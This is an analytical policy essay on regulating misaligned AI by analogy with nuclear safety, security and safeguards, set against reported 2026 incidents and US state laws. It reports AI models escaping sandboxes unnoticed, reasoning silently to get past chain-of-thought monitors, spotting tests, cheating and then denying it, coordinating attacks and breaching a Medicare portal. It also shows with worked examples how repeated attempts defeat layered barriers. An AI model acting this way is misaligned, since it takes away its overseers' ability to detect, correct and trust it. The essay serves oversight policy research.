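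Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, reply that the law does not need to deny that AI systems have intentions, because legal intention has never simply been a description of someone's mental state. In a 1954 Virginia case, a man claimed he was joking when he agreed to sell his farm. The court enforced the sale because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed that he meant it. Gervais and Nay would ask when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a specific purpose, while keeping people responsible for that conduct.

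The two papers disagree less than they seem to, since Ayres and Balkin are also willing to ascribe intentions where the law requires them. A regulator could follow either paper and treat the same break-in as intentional when deciding whether security rules apply, and as a design fault when deciding who pays. The IAEA glossary allows something similar by letting the state determine which unauthorized acts have security implications.

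None of these accounts supports placing misaligned AI under safeguards, because safeguards are concerned with a government's intentions. If a ministry orders a company to hide a dangerous model, inspectors want to know what the ministry is planning, whichever account of the model is right.

### Classifying by behaviour alone

A regulator might avoid the question of intention by looking only at what the system did. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that good monitoring can detect whether a system makes mistakes, attempts unauthorized actions or pursues a strategy that nobody approved. An inspector can identify an unauthorized action by comparing an agent's actions with its permissions, without having to decide what the agent intended.

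This is enough to decide that someone must stop the agent, but not always enough to decide what to repair. The accounting firm's agent would delete the same folder, with the same command, whether it was freeing disk space or hiding something. The firm could solve the first problem with a larger disk. To tell the two apart, an investigator has to know what the agent would have done if the disk had been empty. A classification can therefore leave out whether machines have minds, but it has to include how the system behaves when circumstances change, particularly when a defence is present.

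### Whether the failure responds to the defence

Suppose that a plant has three barriers and that each fails once in 100 tries. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in

100 × 100 × 100 = 1,000,000 tries.

Defence in depth is attractive because three mediocre barriers together make one very good one. But an AI agent can try many times. If each try independently has a chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With *p* at one in a million, the chance of at least one success in 100,000 tries is about 9.5%.

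The barriers may also share a flaw. Three monitors built on the same AI model, for example, may all overlook the same thing. If one try in 1,000 finds the shared flaw, joint failure becomes about a thousand times more likely than before, and an agent needs only 100 tries to reach the same 9.5%. Making each barrier more reliable hardly helps. If each failed only once in 1,000 tries, a calculation that assumes independence would give one joint failure in a billion, but the shared flaw would still let about one try in 1,000 through.

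An agent that remembers what it has learned does better still. If it must get past all three independent barriers by luck in the same try, it needs a million tries on average. If it can tell when it has passed a barrier and can reuse the method that worked, it needs about 100 tries for each, or 300 in all. A flood does not improve in this way from one year to the next, but the OpenAI agents could because they left notes for one another.

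Engineers can limit the number of tries. If a monitor reliably stopped an agent after ten failures, the agent's chance of passing three barriers would be about one in 100,000 if they were independent and about one in 100 if they had the shared flaw. How much several barriers help therefore depends heavily on whether anybody notices the failed attempts.

### What monitors miss

In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a technical report from the UK AI Security Institute, that several properties that make AI systems easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. The monitor is often another AI model that reads an agent's actions, its chain of thought or both.

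To measure how much a model can do without writing its reasoning down, the researchers gave models mathematics problems, allowed no written working, and rated each problem by how long a strong competition student would need. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The best earlier model had managed about six minutes. A monitor that reads chains of thought cannot detect reasoning the model doesn't write down.

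They also told models to leave particular things out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones but still had difficulty doing it consistently over tens of thousands of words. Because the models were following explicit instructions, the result is weak evidence of how often they would leave things out on their own.

In an experiment more relevant to barriers, researchers had models try to escape simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but could not read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. An unnamed newer model, which the institute calls DERWENT, reached 32%.

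The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The researchers tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off and asked it to escape, so they measured whether it could escape, not whether it was inclined to. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps. This fits 凤凰网's account of the institute's conclusion that monitoring still works where bad behaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning. The institute saw no sign that the trend would reverse on its own.

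OpenAI's own research supports the same view. In March 2026, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treated the models' poor control over their written reasoning as a safeguard. By November 2026, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* had found that this control can improve through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and through training on text written by other models. It also found that better basic training improves models' ability to reason without written steps. The researchers call these two abilities imperfect measures of how well monitors work, but they expect monitoring through chains of thought to become harder as models become more intelligent.

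The company had already warned customers in its documentation of a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors could use GPT-6 Astra's reasoning, according to The Stack. Tomek Korbak, then an OpenAI researcher, wrote that this kind of monitoring "has no good substitute now".

These results mostly show that monitors are becoming weaker against every kind of failure. There is less evidence that agents change their behaviour because a monitor is present. OpenAI has found that its agents write noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor is watching. They may be hiding something, or they may just be keeping to the point. When agents tried to tamper with records or monitoring, their reasoning remained readable, so a monitor that read it could still have caught them.

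### Tests that a model recognizes

Monitoring matters less if tests before release can show that a system almost never fails. If its failure rate is *p*, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. That chance is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so 10,000 clean tests give 95% confidence that the system fails no more than about three times in 10,000. An agent that did a million tasks a day could fail about 300 times a day and still be within that limit.

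The calculation also assumes that the system behaves the same when nobody is testing it. Suppose a model recognizes 96% of its tests and always behaves well in those. Only 400 of the 10,000 tests then provide evidence of how it behaves outside recognized tests. The limit rises to about 3/400, or 75 failures in 10,000, 25 times as high. In practice the problem is worse, because the tester does not know which 400 tests to count.

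The 96% comes from a real but weaker result. 凤凰网 reports that in one test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought. A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing that it is, or believe it without acting differently, so the true loss of information is probably smaller than in the example, though nobody knows by how much.

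Recognizing a test does not always make a model behave better. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside its task in nine of 43 runs of the UK institute's test in July 2026. At that rate, a tester who stopped after ten runs would have had roughly a one in ten chance of seeing none. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) that in the institute's replays, the model often concluded for invalid reasons that its targets were simulated people. They found similar results in models from other companies.

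This matters because Ward and colleagues' theory makes intention depend on what an agent believes. In an example they take from philosophy, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis did not intend that death. Similarly, a model that believed its target was a simulation would not have intended to attack a real person.

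But when researchers asked, Mythos 5 often acknowledged that such attacks would do harm, so its stated belief that it was in a simulation may have been more an excuse than a reason. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether newer Claude models attacked less often because they were better trained or because they were aware of being evaluated. If training explains the drop, the failure resembles a fault that engineers have partly repaired. But if the models were responding to the test, the engineers may have repaired much less than the results suggest.

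### The first hours of an incident

*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents. The investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in July appeared on 23 October, but people who discover an incident have to act within hours, when they know much less.

Suppose that an insurance company uses an AI agent to settle medical claims. At two in the morning an alarm shows that the agent has sent 300 customers' records to a server that nobody recognizes. By three o'clock the staff know which account it used, which records left and when. They do not know why, because at least three explanations fit the same log:

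- **Error.** The agent has to send large claims to the company's auditors every night, and its address list contains a server that the auditors gave up last year.
- **Outside manipulation.** A criminal submitted a claim form with hidden text that told the agent to send him the records.
- **Misalignment.** The developer rewarded the agent for settling claims quickly, so it uses a free online service to turn scanned records into text, although the company forbids this.

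Asking the agent is quick, but its answer is weak evidence. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK institute caught all five models it tested cheating on hacking tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. The logs are more reliable if the agent could not alter them, but they may be too long for people to read without more AI help, as a researcher who studied the Hugging Face incident pointed out in Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026).

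At twenty to three, after the staff had blocked the server, the agent sent the remaining records to a different address. This makes misalignment more likely, but perhaps by less than one would expect. Suppose that out of 100 incidents like this one, 70 are errors, 20 are manipulation and 10 are misalignment, and that the agent tries a second address in 5% of errors, 50% of manipulations and 80% of misalignments. It would then try a second address in 21.5 incidents: 3.5 errors, 10 manipulations and 8 misalignments. The second attempt therefore raises the chance of misalignment from 10% to 37%, but manipulation is still more likely, at 47%.

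The staff then search everything the agent read that day for hidden instructions. If such a search finds them nine times in ten when they are there, and this one finds nothing, only one of the ten manipulations remains. The probability of misalignment is now 64%, of error 28% and of manipulation 8%. Nobody has reliable figures like these for real incidents, so the example only illustrates how the evidence combines. The agent's response to a defence cannot establish the cause by itself, since a criminal's instructions may tell the agent to keep trying.

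The best evidence comes from replaying the night's events in an isolated copy of the system and changing one thing at a time. For this, the staff need the same version of the model and exact copies of the agent's instructions, its permissions and everything it read. Saving all of this is as urgent as stopping the agent, because much of it may be gone by morning if the company cleans up first.

| Change in the replay | Error | Outside manipulation | Misalignment |
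|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the auditors' address | The records stop going to the unknown server | No change | No change |
| Remove the claim form with hidden text | No change | The records stay inside | No change |
| Give the agent the records as text | No change | No change | The records stay inside |
| Block the unknown server | The agent reports a failed delivery | The agent may try another address | The agent may try another address |

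The third change is the behavioural test of Ward and colleagues. It guarantees the outcome the agent may have been pursuing and checks whether the agent still breaks the rule.

The staff first have to run the replay without any changes and see the records leave. Otherwise, they can't tell whether a change made any difference. If the agent sends the records in only one run in 20, there is a 36% chance that 20 replays will all be clean. The agent may also recognize the replay and behave better, which would make every change seem to work. Observations from the original night don't have this weakness, which is one reason to monitor agents while they work. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that, after its own incident, the institute made real-time monitoring one of its conditions for resuming its riskiest tests.

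Some incidents have more than one cause. When one OpenAI agent posted "GO" and another resumed its attack, the second agent was following an outside instruction, much like the insurer's agent with the claim form. But the instruction came from another copy of the software, not a criminal, so investigators tracing it would find no person who had wanted the attack. They would have to explain the two agents' behaviour separately, and the developer would have to correct both the first agent's readiness to attack and the second's readiness to take orders.

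## What each answer means for the design of an agency

People who investigate an AI incident need a right to see the logs, somebody to report to and sometimes the power to stop the system. In nuclear governance, these arrangements differ greatly between safety, security and safeguards, so the choice of which one covers misaligned AI would largely determine what inspectors could do.

### How the IAEA divides the work

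The IAEA has six departments. The Department of Nuclear Safety and Security handles safety and security in separate divisions, while the Department of Safeguards employs the inspectors who verify states' declarations. Three others promote peaceful uses of nuclear technology, and the sixth handles administration. Safeguards has long taken more than a third of the agency's regular budget, while accident prevention took 8.9% in 2011.

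The legal instruments are also unequal. Under the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety, states accept duties about where they build nuclear power plants, how they design and run them, and how they prepare for emergencies. About every three years, each state reports on its own plants and the other states question it at a meeting. The convention gives the IAEA no right to inspect, and the IAEA's safety experts visit a plant only when the government invites them.

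The 1980 Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material covers security. At first it dealt mainly with material in international transport and with making theft a crime. An amendment that took effect in 2016 also obliges states to protect their plants and the material they use domestically. The IAEA advises states that ask for help but does not inspect their guards.

Only safeguards agreements give IAEA inspectors a legal right to enter. In 1993 North Korea refused to let them into two sites, and the Board of Governors reported the refusal to the UN Security Council. North Korea still tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

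No department of the IAEA can order a reactor to shut down, but national regulators can. In 1987 the American regulator shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after finding that operators had been sleeping in the control room. An AI agency that copied the IAEA closely would have a right of entry only under safeguards, and it could not order an AI system to be shut down under safety, security or safeguards. To do more, it would need a stronger treaty than the nuclear ones, or national regulators willing to act on its findings.

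### Five designs

The table shows how an AI agency could work under each answer, assuming that governments create it by treaty and national regulators enforce its rules. The entries follow nuclear practice where a precedent exists and are otherwise conjecture.

| Place of misaligned AI | Duty-holder | Staff | Power of entry | Power to stop a system | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | The developer | Engineers and accident investigators | National inspectors enter as a condition of the developer's licence; the agency's experts come by invitation | The national regulator can suspend the licence | Publish incident reports without the details an attacker could use |
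| Security | Whoever runs the agent, and the state against stronger agents | Computer security specialists with clearance | National inspectors can arrive unannounced and stage mock attacks | The operator must be able to stop the agent at once, and the regulator can order it to | Tell only those who need to act |
| Safeguards | The state | Inspectors from many countries | The agency has a treaty right to enter data centres and developers' offices | None; the agency's board can go to the Security Council | Protect commercial information, but give findings to other governments |
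| A fourth department | The developer | Alignment and interpretability researchers | The researchers can examine the model, its training records and its internal activity | The national regulator can refuse or suspend permission on their advice | Publish findings, but keep the tests secret |
| A joint unit | The developer, the operator or the state, depending on the finding | A small team on loan from the three departments | The unit uses the departments' rights | None of its own | See everything, and agree with the departments on what to release |

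Under the safety design, the power to suspend a licence might be too disruptive to use. When a nuclear regulator shuts one reactor, other power stations make up the electricity, but if an AI regulator suspended a model that ten thousand businesses rely on, they would all lose it on the same day. The AI regulator would need less disruptive remedies, such as ordering the developer to withdraw one of the model's permissions or go back to an earlier version.

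Under the security design, stopping an agent is easy because its operator can cancel its password within seconds. Regulating all the operators would be harder, because the world has only a few hundred nuclear power plants, while businesses as small as a dental practice can use AI agents. A security department would probably have to limit its rules to places such as hospitals, banks and waterworks, and only advise everyone else. The design also makes nobody responsible for how an agent is trained, so a hundred hospitals might each restrain the same agent while its developer changed nothing.

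The safeguards design depends on domestic law, because a government cannot declare what it does not know and would first have to require its developers to report to it. Other governments would then get the information they want most, but no quick way to act on it.

A fourth department would need relatively few people. METR's inquiry at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half people for eleven weeks, or 27.5 person-weeks. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects that international rules for the most advanced AI could focus on five to ten companies. Two such inquiries a year at each of ten companies would take 550 person-weeks, or about twelve full-time staff. Even if a search for unintended goals took five times as long, 60 people would be enough, compared with the IAEA's 2,556 staff in 2022. Finding researchers with the right skills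 would be harder, because developers compete for the same people.

The department's researchers would also have to work on the developer's premises, because any copy of the weights they took away would be one more that somebody could steal.

The treaty could keep the departments from ignoring a joint unit by requiring them to answer each of its findings in writing within, say, three days, and by letting the unit take the matter to the agency's board if they don't. The unit would then have some influence, but it could not stop a system itself.

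### Publishing and withholding

In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer urged the company to warn other plants, but no clear warning reached them. Eighteen months later, operators at Three Mile Island made much the same mistake, and about half the reactor's core melted. Safety specialists publish accounts of near misses so that others don't repeat the mistakes.

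Security specialists withhold such accounts because a description of how an intruder got through a fence can help the next intruder, at least until every plant with the same kind of fence has fixed the weakness.

An incident with a misaligned agent calls for both openness and secrecy. A city library might reserve books for its readers with an AI agent that its developer trained to shorten waiting times. The agent might discover that the reservation software obeys commands hidden in a reader's name, and use this to cancel other libraries' reservations. If three hundred libraries use the software and the agency publishes the details, the libraries can protect themselves, but anyone who wants their readers' addresses can also use the details to get in.

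The standard compromise in computer security is that whoever finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and publishes after the maker has repaired it. This works for the reservation software, because the repair ends the danger. It works less well for what the agent has learned, because other developers' models may have the same tendency and nobody can fix them all by a certain date. If the agency waits to publish, those developers go on training their models in the same way, but if it publishes at once, a criminal may learn which instructions trigger the behaviour.

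Unlike a nuclear agency, an AI agency has to consider that the systems it regulates can read its reports, as OpenAI's agents read the paper about their own test. If the agency explained exactly how a monitor caught one agent, it might help a later one avoid being caught.

A reasonable rule would be to publish what the agent did, what kind of control failed and what in its training may have caused the behavior. The agency would withhold the exact test, how the monitor works and any flaw that still needs repair. Outsiders would then have to trust the agency about the withheld part, as they have to trust METR about the evidence that Anthropic removed. All the departments would need to follow the same rule, or the safety department might publish something the security department still wanted to keep secret. The IAEA can at least settle such a dispute between safety and security within one department.

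### What three American states chose

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws imposing duties on the largest AI developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the laws share a basic template. They are the best evidence of how legislators sort these risks when they have to write an enforceable rule.

All three define a "critical safety incident" in nearly identical words. The definition appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the California act, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which began as bill SB 315. It covers four kinds of event:

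- Unauthorized access to a model's weights, or unauthorized changes or copying, results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and does harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring".

Deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to bring it out and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. The incident may be a cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human". This wording mostly removes the need to decide whether a model has intentions, although murder and theft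 still depend on what the human would have intended.

The laws therefore put the theft of a model's weights and a model's deception of its developer under one duty, with the same kind of report going to the same office. But a developer may have to report deception before it has hurt anybody, while it generally has to report theft only after somebody is dead or injured. A security specialist would find this odd, since the time to act on stolen weights is before the thief uses them.

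| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer establishes, or has facts to believe, that an incident has occurred | 72 hours after the developer has facts to believe that an incident has occurred |
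| If people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| First yearly summary without names | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 |
| Compulsory independent audit | No | No | Yearly from 2028 |

A developer can meet the reporting deadlines before it knows what caused the event. The first report needs little more than the date, the reason the event qualifies and a short description, and the developer can correct it later. This is useful when misaligned AI may be the cause, because an error, a hijacking and an unintended goal can look the same for days.

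None of the reporting sections lets an office order a model stopped. New York requires large developers to file a disclosure statement to operate in the state, but the statement covers matters such as owners and contact details, so the requirement is closer to registering a company than to licensing a reactor. The state's penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the limits had been $10 million and $30 million. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of yearly revenue for a company that makes $500 million, the smallest that counts as large under the law.

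The original version of New York's RAISE Act also defined an incident more broadly. According to the National Law Review, it included theft, inadvertent release and "escape of model weights", so one list covered crime, human error and a model copying itself. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* also lists a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". An event had to be evidence that the model could cause critical harm, but nobody had to have been hurt. The final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, brought key definitions closer to California's, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains. The narrower text saves the office from handling many trivial reports, but it also leaves out most of the near misses that a safety department would learn from.

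The states keep incidents more secret than plans. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments. They may remove trade secrets and sensitive security details if they describe the kind of information removed and explain why. Incident reports are exempt from the states' freedom of information laws, and the yearly summaries combine them without names, so other developers would find it hard to learn from one company's accident. The offices can pass reports to other parts of government, but the reporting sections do not require anyone to tell the victim.

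#### The audits in Illinois

Illinois goes further than the other two states. Its governor signed the law on 6 July 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), it is the first to make developers hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor has a right to all the material it reasonably needs, including anything the developer has removed from its public documents, which METR did not have at Anthropic. The developer can require the auditor to read the material on the developer's premises, and can restrict note-taking and copying.

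Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer has to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, although the payment cannot depend on the result and neither may have a financial interest in the other. An auditor who wants to be hired again the next year may still prefer not to criticize the developer.

The audit resembles safeguards more than safety, because the auditor compares what a developer promised with what it did. The developer must include a promise about the risk that a model used inside the company evades oversight. An auditor could discover that a developer never ran the monitors described in its framework. But if the developer ran them and they missed an unintended goal in the model, the auditor would find nothing wrong.

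#### The renamed British institute

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced a focus on risks such as cyber attacks, chemical and biological weapons, and crime. The institute has continued to work on misaligned AI under its new name. In July 2025 it launched a fund of about £15 million for alignment research, and in 2026 it investigated Claude Mythos 5's behaviour in a test the institute had run.

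The American laws support the same conclusion, since they call the theft of a model a *safety* incident. An agency's name matters less than its duties, staff and legal powers. But the name could matter later if a finance ministry cut a security institute's budget and asked which of its projects were really about security.

### The Medicare breach under each design

The breach of Australia's Medicare portal is a good test of the designs because the developer was in one country and the victim in another. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes how the news reached the Australian government, using emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November 2026. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after going back through billions of test and training runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency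 that runs Medicare, at an address where the public can report security flaws. Staff there checked the inbox once a day and found the email almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived.

OpenAI says it waited because it wanted to finish its investigation and then give the agencies a detailed account, but it now accepts that it should have shared its early findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

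The table compares what happened with what each design might have produced. The safety design and the fourth department use New York's 72-hour deadline. Because the flaw was still open, the security design and the joint unit use the 24-hour deadline that American states reserve for imminent danger. The safeguards design allows 30 days after the end of the month, the deadline for routine reports in INFCIRC/153, the model nuclear agreement.

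| Design | Who is told first | By when | Who investigates | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | Services Australia, through a public inbox | 10 September | OpenAI, then Services Australia and other government agencies | The prime minister's account in September and the tabled emails in November |
| Safety | The American regulator, which tells Australia's | 15 August | Accident investigators with access to OpenAI's training records | A report on the causes, without the commands the agent used |
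| Security | Services Australia and the government's cyber defenders | 13 August | Computer security specialists in Australia | A short notice after the portal is secure |
| Safeguards | The American government, which tells the agency | 30 September | Nobody, unless inspectors suspect that somebody is hiding something | Perhaps a line in a yearly report |
| Fourth department | The department's researchers, who tell Australia | 15 August | The researchers, who replay the task with the same model | What the agent did and the likely reason, but not the new tests |
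| Joint unit | All three departments and Services Australia | 13 August | One investigator from each department | One report that the departments have agreed on |

The security design helps Services Australia most at first, because the people who can fix the vulnerability hear about it within a day. But it gives nobody the job of finding out why an agent researching medical spending broke into a server, so the same model might do it again in another country. Under the safety design or the fourth department, investigators would look for the reason. The joint unit could both warn people quickly and find the reason if its investigators worked well together. The safeguards design would have been slower than what actually happened, because a breach with no missing chips or weights would be routine under rules written for missing material.

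The safety design also has a weakness, since Australia would depend on an American regulator to pass on the news. Nuclear law addressed this problem after Chernobyl. The Soviet Union did not tell its neighbours about the accident in 1986, and workers at a Swedish power plant noticed the radiation two days later. Within five months, governments had written a convention that obliges a state to notify others without delay of an accident that could affect them. An AI treaty could contain the same duty.

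The breach began on 18 June, or 19 June in Australian time. OpenAI took about 55 days to discover it and another 29 to report it, so even the 24-hour rule would have cut only 28 of the 84 days. To shorten the rest of the delay, a regulator would have to require developers to monitor their agents as they run, which it could do under either safety or security.

The victim also has to be easy to reach. New York makes large developers name three people whom officials can contact. Governments would likewise need to name people whom developers can contact, with somebody on duty at night.

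None of the three states' current laws would have required OpenAI to report the breach, even if all three had been in force. Nobody died or was hurt, the damage was far below a billion dollars, and there is no sign that the agent deceived OpenAI to get past its controls. New York's original wording might have covered the agent's behaviour, though a lawyer could have argued that reading files in a statistics portal did not suggest critical harm.

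According to Information Age, government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. A treaty could settle the timing in advance by giving the victim a set period to fix the vulnerability, after which either side could publish.

### Proposals for an international agency

Belfield's September 2024 paper gives one of the fuller descriptions of an "IAEA for AI". National governments would regulate their own developers, and an International AI Agency would harmonize and monitor their rules. The agency would also promote research and help countries share the benefits of AI, as the IAEA does with nuclear technology. Countries would have a strong reason to join because those outside could not import the most advanced chips.

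The national rules combine all three pillars. Before a large training run, a developer might have to present a safety case. The developer would also have to protect its weights from theft, and Belfield points out that no company then met the third of five security levels, which should stop most criminal gangs and insiders. Inspectors could check that nobody had tampered with chips or diverted them. Governments would stop runs in their own countries that broke the rules, a power that the IAEA lacks.

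Belfield's plan includes misaligned AI, since he expects official tests to cover loss of control. But he traces governments' interest mainly to malicious people who might use AI to make cyber or biological weapons, and he wrote before the incidents of 2026. His international agency is closest to the safeguards design and leaves safety and security largely to national regulators. It could verify that a country tested its models for unintended goals, but the country's own testers would have to find those goals.

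The UN Security Council discussed misaligned AI on 23 September 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, reported that it was the Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face spoke, as did Yoshua Bengio, who told the ambassadors that agents had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to conceal cheating. He said these "would be crimes if committed by a human".

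This description belongs to security, but he called for licensing the most advanced AI, which is a safety remedy. The two are compatible if the developer is the duty-holder, because its licence can make it responsible for an agent's attacks.

At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses, which safety specialists learn from. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that countries could begin by agreeing on safety measures, tests and basic requirements for oversight.

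The next day he told the Security Council that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because "we acted to hold their makers to account", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Doing the same for AI would make developers the duty-holders, as in the safety design. He also called for common methods to "evaluate and verify risks", which sounds more like safeguards. His phrase "credible and independent oversight" could describe any of the five designs.

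Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados, the summit's host, came closer to naming misaligned AI. She said participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep the most advanced models under human control. This goal does not specify a design, but an agency with that mandate would have to examine what the models do, as well as who owns them and where the chips are.

Governments may not want to go so far. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) notes that in September President Donald Trump had leading AI executives sign an agreement that relies mainly on self-regulation. An agency without the United States would have no right to enter most of the leading companies. Nuclear history also suggests how much governments can agree on in a year. After Chernobyl, they took five months to agree to warn one another about accidents, but eight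 years to adopt the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which still gave inspectors no right of entry. By Guterres's deadline, governments could probably agree on a duty to report AI incidents across borders, but probably not on a right to examine models inside a developer's offices.
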